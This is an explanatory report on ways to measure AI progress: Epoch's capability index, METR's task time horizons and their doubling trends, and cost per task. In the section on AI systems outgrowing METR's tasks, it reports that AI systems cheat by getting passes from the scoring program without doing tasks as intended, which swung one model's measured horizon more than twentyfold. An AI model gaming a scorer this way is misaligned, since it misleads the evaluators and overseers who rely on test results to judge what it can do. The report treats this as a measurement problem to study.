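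Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on their choice of benchmarks, scale and data. In the main analysis, the best models' ability rose by 0.55 raw units a year. In 100 repetitions with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks, the median yearly rise was 0.54, and 95 percent of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Fixing the scale with a different benchmark changed the abilities very little. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the yearly rise to 0.42.

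These checks show that the trend does not depend on one benchmark, but they cannot show that the benchmarks as a group are representative, because every subset came from the same pool. The estimates are also least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. When nearly all models score close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores provide little information about its difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains how Epoch has since changed the statistics behind the index to improve its estimates of uncertainty.

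### The series and the faster rate after April 2024

Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so old scores can change slightly. The table gives some scores from two editions, with uncertainty intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Data to December 2025 | Data to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 (115–133) | 126.2 (121–130) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) | 130 (fixed) |
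| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 (140–144) | 142.7 (141–144) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 (152–158) | 153.1 (151–155) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | – | 161.7 (159–165) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162.5 (159–166) |

Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Lee's later estimate, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, is 166. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places.

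Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record when they came out. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 dates for the breakpoint. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024, with a rise of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after.

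Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Two lines did better on both. When Epoch repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled datasets, two lines did better 90 percent of the time on one criterion and about 80 percent on the other. The 90 percent interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but its size and timing are uncertain.

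Epoch's table also shows that progress before the break was uneven. Google's GLaM scored 109.0 in December 2021 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 fifteen months later, a rise of about 13 points a year. In the next thirteen months the record rose by only 1.5 points. The 8.3 figure averages these two periods. The early scores are very uncertain (GLaM's interval runs from 89 to 116), and Epoch advises caution with data from before 2023. If the scores are taken at face value, progress after April 2024 was much faster than in the year before it, but only slightly faster than in the fifteen months before GPT-4.

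Ho and colleagues had already found a break in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times. But on artificial data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Epoch's first analysis did not test whether a smooth curve would fit better than two lines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each shape to the data up to some date, measured its prediction errors over the next six months, and repeated this with later dates. It did this for four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score on mathematics tests, and a combined score on WeirdML, a programming benchmark.

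The first three had accelerated. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best, but several other upward-bending curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. For WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it may have missed a change in the trend.

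The agreement between the three accelerating measures is weaker evidence than it appears. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and where, as Epoch notes, developers have concentrated their training. Most of the problem sets in the mathematics score are also in the index.

The record has risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about 15 points a year.

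### What a straight line in index points means

Epoch describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The two steps are equal because the formula makes them equal: on any given benchmark, each adds the same amount to the log odds. That is a convention about ability. To see why, define a new ability *A* = e^*C* and a new difficulty *B* = e^*D*. The same formula becomes

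score / (1 − score) = (*A*/*B*)^α.

This version predicts the same scores as the original for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could favour one version over the other. In the worked example, Old, Middle and New have abilities of 0, 2 and 4 on the original scale, and 1, 7.4 and 55 on the new one. If they came out a year apart, progress would be linear on the original scale and exponential on the new one.

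The S-shaped curve is a choice too. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which the score rises in a straight line with ability between 0 and 100 percent. It fitted the data about equally well, explaining 87 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 86 percent for the S-curve. In the worked example, Middle beats Old by 38 percentage points on the easy test, and New beats Middle by 46 on the hard one. If both tests had the same slope, the straight-line formula would make ability gaps proportional to these score gaps, so progress that is steady under the S-curve would appear to accelerate slightly.

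The data constrain the index because they can be used to test whether a single ability explains the scores. If it does, a model that beats another on one benchmark should, apart from noise, beat it on all of them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, connects such tests to additive conjoint measurement, a theory of when orderings are regular enough to support an interval scale. Its caveats include that researchers can choose the curve that links ability to scores, and that there may be more than one ability.

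A straight line on the index can correspond to very different practical effects. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a sevenfold yearly increase in the length of task a system can finish. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer who could use only work of that standard would have gained nothing from any of the six, whatever their scores, though other employers may find imperfect work useful.

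People's impressions do not match the scale either. On the raw scale, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is about 1.0 and GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 is about 0.6, yet many people found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump seem smaller, or that sparse data distorted GPT-3's score. How impressed people are may also not be proportional to log odds.

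According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to an outside unit such as human working time, but this also makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

### One number for several abilities

Model rankings differ slightly across benchmarks, although a single ability score implies one order for all of them. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the general index, but on the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. These gaps are about as large as the uncertainty in the top models' general scores, so the reversal is weak evidence by itself.

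Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tend to do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by their colleague Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension in the same kind of data and named it "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

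Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully describes a model. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative, and it predicts well for most benchmarks with plenty of data. Epoch has since added separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

An index that predicts well at any one date may still measure different abilities at the start and end of a long trend. Many older benchmarks test common sense and reading, while many newer ones test mathematics, programming and computer use. Results from models that took both old and new tests can put those tests on one scale only if the tests measure the same ability.

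### Choosing benchmarks and training for them

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues concede that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The index also counts each benchmark as one unit, however many questions it has, so splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI planned to let users who disagree with its selection choose their own benchmarks. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic already has its own version of the index, which METR used in a study of the company.

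Developers may publish only their best results, so Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

Training aimed at benchmarks is harder to detect. Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one leading developer had published a score on it. They took nine such benchmarks and ten others, all from 2024 or later, and estimated every model's ability from each group. The estimates were 0.12 raw units higher on the optimized-for group, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so the difference was not statistically significant.

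That is mildly reassuring, but the test could easily miss the problem. Whether a developer publishes a benchmark score is a poor indicator of whether it trained for that benchmark, and the test covers only nineteen benchmarks. If developers train on tasks that resemble benchmarks in general, scores in both groups will rise together and the comparison will not reveal the training. Epoch acknowledges that such training can make the index overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do more of it. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest.

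If training for benchmarks had inflated every model's score since 2022 by the same amount, such as 3 points, the slope of the trend would not change. But if this training became more effective after 2024, as developers trained more on tasks that a program can check, some of the measured acceleration would be inflation.

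## Task time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures time horizons in a unit everyone already knows, the working time a skilled person needs for a software task. A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, has no meaning outside the index because Epoch chose the unit. METR's chart of time horizons is probably the best-known picture of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares it with Moore's law and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to beat each other's scores on it.

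### Timing people and AI systems on the same tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks in three groups.

- 66 single-step tasks take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One asks which of four file names belongs to a shell script, a small program of typed commands.
- 97 software tasks take between a minute and 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56.
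- Seven machine learning research tasks all have a fixed length of eight hours.

A program scores every attempt, so each task needs an answer that a program can check.

METR then timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on the tasks. They had about five years' experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, which is the geometric mean of their times. For example, if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. On the two groups of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

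Each AI system tried each task about eight times, working alone with software tools. METR turned every result into a pass or a fail, using a threshold meant to represent human performance. How long the AI system took did not affect whether it passed.

The measure is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. This was true of these tasks, where the logarithm of the time people took accounted for about four fifths of the variation in the AI systems' average success rates.

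### From success rates to a horizon

For each AI system, Kwa and colleagues fitted the formula

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's human time and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch index. The fit determines *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50 percent, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In the Epoch index, a benchmark's difficulty comes from the AI systems' own results. Here it comes from a stopwatch.

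Suppose an AI system tries 20 tasks at each of five lengths, once each.

| Human time | Successes out of 20 | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 minutes | 13 | 65% | 75% |
| 16 minutes | 13 | 65% | 50% |
| 64 minutes | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 256 minutes | 1 | 5% | 10% |

The values that make these results most probable, found by a program using base-2 logarithms, are *h* = 16 minutes and β = 0.55. With these values, the odds of success are 9 to 1 on one-minute tasks and fall by a factor of three each time the task length quadruples, reaching 1 to 1 at 16 minutes and 1 to 9 at 256 minutes. The fitted rates add up to 50 successes, the same as the observed total.

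The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log odds of 1.39. Dividing by β gives 2.52, so the 80% horizon is 2.52 doublings shorter than 16 minutes, or 2.8 minutes.

The fitted curve is too high at 4 minutes and too low at 16 because its formula requires a steady decline, but success did not fall between those lengths. Joining the same hundred results, grouped by task length, with straight lines on a log-odds scale would put the 50% horizon at about 26 minutes, compared with 16 from the fitted curve.

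METR's actual calculation also adjusts for groups of similar tasks by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts as three tasks.

### The series and its doubling time

The table lists some published 50% horizons.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
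| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues measured the time horizons of GPT-2 and o3. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for models from GPT-3.5 to o1, and for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The Mythos figure is from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR publishes new results.

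Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The fit gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. As a rough check, the horizons of GPT-2 and o3 differ by 11.7 doublings and their release dates by about 2,250 days, or 193 days per doubling.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. The doubling time calculated from the new horizons depended heavily on where the series began.

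| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, from 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| January 2026, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

If the horizon grows from GPT-5's three hours at the slowest of these rates, it will reach 35 hours, about one working week, in two years. At the fastest rate, it will reach 884 hours, or more than five months of work. Growth already showed signs of speeding up in 2025, when o3 exceeded the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain. But a series that starts in 2024 covers only two years and few record-setting models, so its 89-day doubling time is much less certain than the 207-day one.

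### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would not change. Tasks of the same length also vary a good deal in difficulty for AI systems, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every system's horizon together.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human task times affect the results. METR treats each task's human time as known exactly, although it may rest on a few successful attempts or on an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised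 the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because successful attempts alone underestimate the length of tasks that people often fail. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. The recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short compared with the easy ones, which would understate the horizons of recent models and overstate the doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this bias, but METR could settle the question by releasing data on who attempted which task.

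### When AI systems outgrow the tasks

Estimating a horizon requires both tasks that the system can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. Even with the 89-day doubling time, that range covers almost eleven months of progress. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying that the measurement was extremely noisy.

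Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the noise to METR having few very long tasks, whose human times are more often guesses. In January 2026 she had predicted a record horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 made her think this forecast was much too cautious, although she did not take the model's 12-hour figure literally.

Small decisions in the analysis also matter more for horizons near the suite's upper limit. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, or about a month's progress at the 89-day rate, and affected older models less. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so it gave only a lower bound for Mythos.

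How cheating is scored can matter far more. An AI system cheats if it gets a pass from the scoring program without doing the task as intended. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. Counting cheating runs as failures gives a lower horizon than counting them as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, so the choice of scoring rule shifted the estimate by more than a year of measured progress. The two higher figures come from extending the fitted curve well past the longest tasks in the suite, which take people about 30 hours, and METR does not consider these figures robust.

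METR responded with a harder task suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the first results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. This doubling time is longer than the 89 days estimated in January but only slightly more than half the 207 days reported in the original paper. The update also introduces METR's own capability model, the MCI.

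Longer time horizons depend less on timed human attempts and more on estimates, which are hard to avoid when tasks take a month. METR usually wants about four timed attempts per task. For a month-long task, or 167 working hours, four attempts would take 668 hours. Ten such tasks would need over two and a half times as much human work as the entire 2025 study.

### Equal multiples and unequal steps

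METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether these steps are equally hard for AI systems. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

In the main model, a task's difficulty has three parts: the difficulty expected from how long it takes people, a shift shared by all tasks in its family, and a deviation of its own. The curve that converts human time into difficulty can bend but never turns downward. The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for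 AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

They tested the model on task families they had left out of the fit, using twelve measures of prediction quality. It did better than a version of METR's method on all twelve, although the differences for individual AI systems were mostly too small to be certain. The gains came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For some of them, the new horizon was outside METR's 95 percent confidence interval. The reason is the same as in the worked example, where the flat stretch between 4 and 16 minutes moved the horizon from 16 minutes to 26.

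In the flat band, a small gain in ability can take a system from completing half of the 3-minute tasks to completing nearly half of the 30-minute ones. This makes it risky to judge from the chart whether progress sped up or slowed down while the leading systems were passing through the band. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth. No one knows how ability converts to time horizon beyond 30 hours, where another flat band could make the horizon double faster or a steep one could slow the doubling.

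Their model also gives each AI system a plain ability score, like an index. They rescaled these scores using two constants chosen to best fit METR's chart, then raised 2 to the power of the result. This reproduced METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly better than their own corrected horizons did.

The reason is that METR's formula assumes a straight-line conversion between ability and the logarithm of human time. An AI system's ability score depends on its results on every task, so a flat band in one part of the range hardly changes it. METR's method estimates this ability fairly well and then converts it into hours, even in the band where the conversion is wrong. Any two measures of the same steadily improving systems will agree to some extent, and the two free constants increase the agreement. But the result suggests that METR's chart is partly a capability index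 labeled in hours. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone who believes the conversion isn't a straight line stop calling the quantity a time horizon, though they think it may be valuable as a measure of ability.

### Fifty percent, eighty percent and reliability

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar and that reliability has always been the central problem with generative AI. A task suite with little room left to measure time horizons at 50 percent success still has plenty at 80 percent, and more at 95.

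Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Requiring a higher success rate therefore shortened the horizons without slowing their growth much, at least up to early 2025. METR could not measure 95% horizons with any confidence, because a few odd failures on short tasks would determine the result.

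The same model can look very different at the 50% and 80% success levels. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimates for that model. Its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the highest METR had recorded by late 2025, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who pointed out the poor returns in the scaling laws, suggested a simple link between the two horizons. Suppose an AI system runs a constant risk of making a fatal mistake during each minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success then halves with every additional *h* minutes, like the remaining atoms of a radioactive substance:

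*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

This is the earlier *p*ⁿ example with minutes in place of steps. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

The constant-risk model's factor of three is less than the four to six that Kwa and colleagues found. For Opus 4.5, it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, over three times the actual estimate. Both of Opus 4.5's horizons were uncertain, but the gap is in the same direction as in Kwa and colleagues' results. AI systems fail on more short tasks than a constant risk would imply, given how many long ones they complete.

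Tasks of equal length must therefore differ in their risk of failure, or the risk must fall as a task goes on, perhaps because the system notices its mistakes. Nguyen and Fithian found strong signs that tasks differ in risk. If each run succeeded independently with the probability METR's formula gives, an AI system's repeated runs at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60 percent of the time. They did so 83 percent of the time. A 50% horizon of an hour therefore mostly means that the system can do about half of the one-hour tasks and can't do the rest, not that it has an even chance on each.

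This partly changes Marcus's objection. A user may get much better than 50% reliability from a system by learning which tasks it can do, but perhaps not if they can't identify those tasks in advance. For someone who needs 99% success on unfamiliar tasks, the horizon is far shorter than the headline 50% horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes under Ord's model, or about 2 minutes under METR's formula with the slope from the worked example, though nobody has measured either figure.

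Marcus also points out that Claude Mythos was not far off trend on the Epoch index, which covers more than software. That is a fair reason not to treat its time horizon as a break with the past. But it doesn't contradict the exponential growth on METR's chart, because the index can rise in a straight line while the horizon keeps doubling.

### Whose time, and what kind of work

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further than Marcus and finds it hard to say what of substance we can learn from the chart. His two main complaints are that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

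METR's data support part of the second complaint. In a separate experiment, Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of real changes to METR's software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, who already knew it well. The AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If those ratios held generally, a 12-hour horizon would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours for an employer with experienced staff. The ratio affects the level of the curve but changes its growth rate only if the ratio differs between short and long tasks.

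On realism, Witkin draws on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores them all, none involves dealing with other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues had rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is useful evidence against the idea that progress is confined to tidy problems, but it is limited because even the messiest tasks needed a result that a program could check.

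Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to the real software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The horizon grew exponentially there too, doubling about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Growth was no slower on these more realistic tasks, but they suspect that the faster doubling came partly from how people had estimated the repair times. Those estimates were for engineers who knew the code, and may have been too short for the easier repairs.

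The November update deals with open-ended work more directly. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations of AI and to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Both tasks require judgment, and developers can't easily train for them by having a program check the answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI forecasts, welcomed the move towards such tasks and was not surprised by the results.

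Two tasks can't establish a trend, but they show that a model can have a long horizon on checkable software tasks and still do poorly on work that METR's own staff do every day. Estimates from AI laboratories' daily work support this. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon there at 9 to 16 minutes.

### The case for horizon as the trajectory variable

The best reason to choose horizon is that its unit stays the same when the test changes. Epoch needs a statistical link to join an old benchmark to a harder one, whereas METR can add longer tasks and keep measuring in minutes. When METR switched to the larger suite in January 2026, most of the re-estimated horizons stayed within their old confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon went from 289 minutes to 320, and was 293 in the figures Lewis used later. These changes are tiny compared with the curve's rise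 from seconds to hours.

This makes it possible to put GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on one chart, a little like the chart of 143 aircraft from 1913 to 1997. Anyone can also check a horizon against experience, unlike 150 index points or a loss of 0.76. For example, a manager who hears that a system can do half of all four-hour tasks can give it some to test the claim.

The horizon is a proxy for a service, so it can reflect any technical change that gets more work done, whether in pretraining, post-training or the tools around the model. Marcus complains that the chart does not show what caused the improvements, many of which he attributes to tools such as code interpreters. That is a real gap when the goal is to explain progress, but an advantage when the goal is to measure the service.

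### Where human time stops predicting

All of these advantages depend on human time being a good guide to difficulty. Marcus, who criticised METR's chart in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), praises the care that went into the tasks but considers this premise flawed. The relationship between human time and AI success is strong overall on METR's software tasks, despite the flat band, but it can be weak elsewhere. In 2025 Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR tried the method on other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian report that Kwa and Cheng found little correlation between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and doubted that the time horizon was a sound measure there. In 2026 Matthias Mertens and colleagues found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of labour-market tasks.

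When success depends only weakly on task length, a small change in success rates can move the horizon a lot. Suppose a system succeeds on 55 percent of one-minute tasks and 45 percent of 16-hour tasks, and its success rate declines evenly in between on a logarithmic scale of task length. Its 50% horizon is about half an hour. A new version that does 5 percentage points better at every length would have a horizon of 16 hours. That is about five doublings, for an improvement most users would barely notice.

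Nguyen and Fithian observe that AI systems may still have a measurable ability in such a domain, and tasks a measurable difficulty, even if human time is the wrong unit. They suggest that something other than human time may be the best label for robot tasks. But if each domain needs its own unit, the horizon cannot be a single measure for deep learning as a whole. At present it is a good measure of one important service, software work with checkable results.

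The time horizon also ignores the resources an AI system uses. A system that completes an eight-hour task for a few dollars counts the same as one that spends thousands, so METR uses a separate measure, the expenditure horizon, to account for spending.

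## Cost per task

Adding cost to a chart of AI progress requires specifying which cost, because claims that AI is getting cheaper or more expensive refer to at least four different quantities. Some of these can rise while others fall.

### Four quantities and one example

Price per token is what a provider charges for the text a model reads and writes, usually quoted per million tokens. Price at fixed capability is the lowest price a buyer can pay for a given level of performance on a given date. Cost per completed task is total spending on attempts divided by the number of tasks completed. The cost of running the best system is the price of one attempt with the highest-scoring system at the time.

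Suppose one year's best system costs $10 per million tokens, uses 100,000 tokens per task and completes 40 of 100 tasks. The next year's best system costs $1 per million tokens, uses 2 million tokens per task and completes 80. If users stop the new system after 50,000 tokens per task, it completes 40, as many as the old one.

| Quantity | Old | New | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | falls tenfold |
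| Price at fixed capability (40 tasks in 100), per attempt | $1 | $0.05 | falls twentyfold |
| Cost per completed task, best system | $2.50 | $2.50 | none |
| Cost of running the best system, per attempt | $1 | $2 | doubles |

A journalist could truthfully report that AI had become ten times cheaper, twenty times cheaper, no cheaper or twice as expensive. The cost per completed task stayed flat only because the cost per attempt and the success rate both doubled. It would have risen to $3.33 if the new system had completed 60 tasks, and fallen to $2.22 if it had completed 90.

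The $2.50 is also an average over very different tasks. Stopping the new system early on all 100 tasks costs $5 and completes the 40 easiest. Running it to the end on all 100 costs $200 and completes 80, so the other 40 cost an extra $195, or almost $5 each. A user who can recognise failures could try the short run first and repeat only the 60 failed tasks at full length. That would complete the same 80 tasks for $125, or $1.56 each, with no change in the technology.

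Even the price per token is a simplification, because providers charge different rates for new input, recently processed input, and output. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of a coding agent running with little reasoning. Recently processed input made up 90 percent of the agent's tokens but only 27 percent of its cost, while output made up less than 4 percent of the tokens and more than half the cost.

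### Along the frontier and beyond it

A graph can show each available system's cost per attempt on the horizontal axis and the share of tasks it completes on the vertical axis. The upper left edge of the points is a trade-off frontier like the one for aircraft, along which a buyer can get a higher score only by paying more. Price at fixed capability is the cost at which the frontier reaches a chosen score, and the cost of running the best system is the cost at the frontier's highest point. Cost per completed task is a system's cost per attempt divided by the share of tasks it completes.

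ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, publishes its results as charts that show cost as well as score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI at a high setting. Few buyers would pay that much, but a ranking by score alone would leave out the cost.

Longer reasoning moves a system along the frontier. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* reports that a coding agent given the original description of one software bug fixed it 47 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 99 percent at high effort. With more structured descriptions, the success rate averaged over all effort levels was 99.6 percent, so a person could replace much of the reasoning by writing a better description. On four of the study's five bugs, the agent nearly always succeeded at every effort level, so extra reasoning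 would have added cost with almost no benefit.

A better model moves the frontier outward, so buyers get more for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 doubled its predecessor's score on one benchmark at a lower cost per task. If the claim is right, Opus 5 is an improvement however much weight a buyer gives to cost.

Image recognition has a longer record. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) plots accuracy on ImageNet against the number of arithmetic operations needed to classify one picture.

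| Model | Year | Operations per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1.42 billion | 56.5% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 1.14 billion | 70.6% |
| NoisyStudent-B1 | 2019 | 1.40 billion | 81.5% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 2021 | 1,040 billion | 90.2% |

In the first three rows, the frontier moves outward: accuracy rises by 25 points with roughly the same amount of arithmetic per picture. The last model gained another 9 points but needed over 700 times as much arithmetic. Arithmetic per picture grew exponentially across the most accurate models of each year. Desislavov and colleagues found that a model with similar accuracy that needed much less arithmetic usually followed within a couple of years.

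A chart of the best score by date combines improvement at a given cost with improvement that accompanies higher spending. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores rose over time, first overall and then with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the rate of improvement was about half as high at constant cost, so roughly half of the measured progress accompanied higher spending. The difference was much smaller on competition mathematics and software repair. They suggest that scores on these two gained more from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model.

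The main argument for treating cost as part of the performance variable is that a trajectory in Dosi's sense is an improvement in trade-offs, while loss, benchmark scores and time horizon each measure only what a system achieves. Plotting these measures against cost can show whether developers have improved the trade-off or only moved along it by spending a different amount.

### How quickly a fixed level becomes cheaper

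Epoch AI tracked the price per token at fixed capability on six benchmarks over about three years. For each milestone, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, it found the cheapest model that had reached that level and fitted a trend to the prices. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the milestone.

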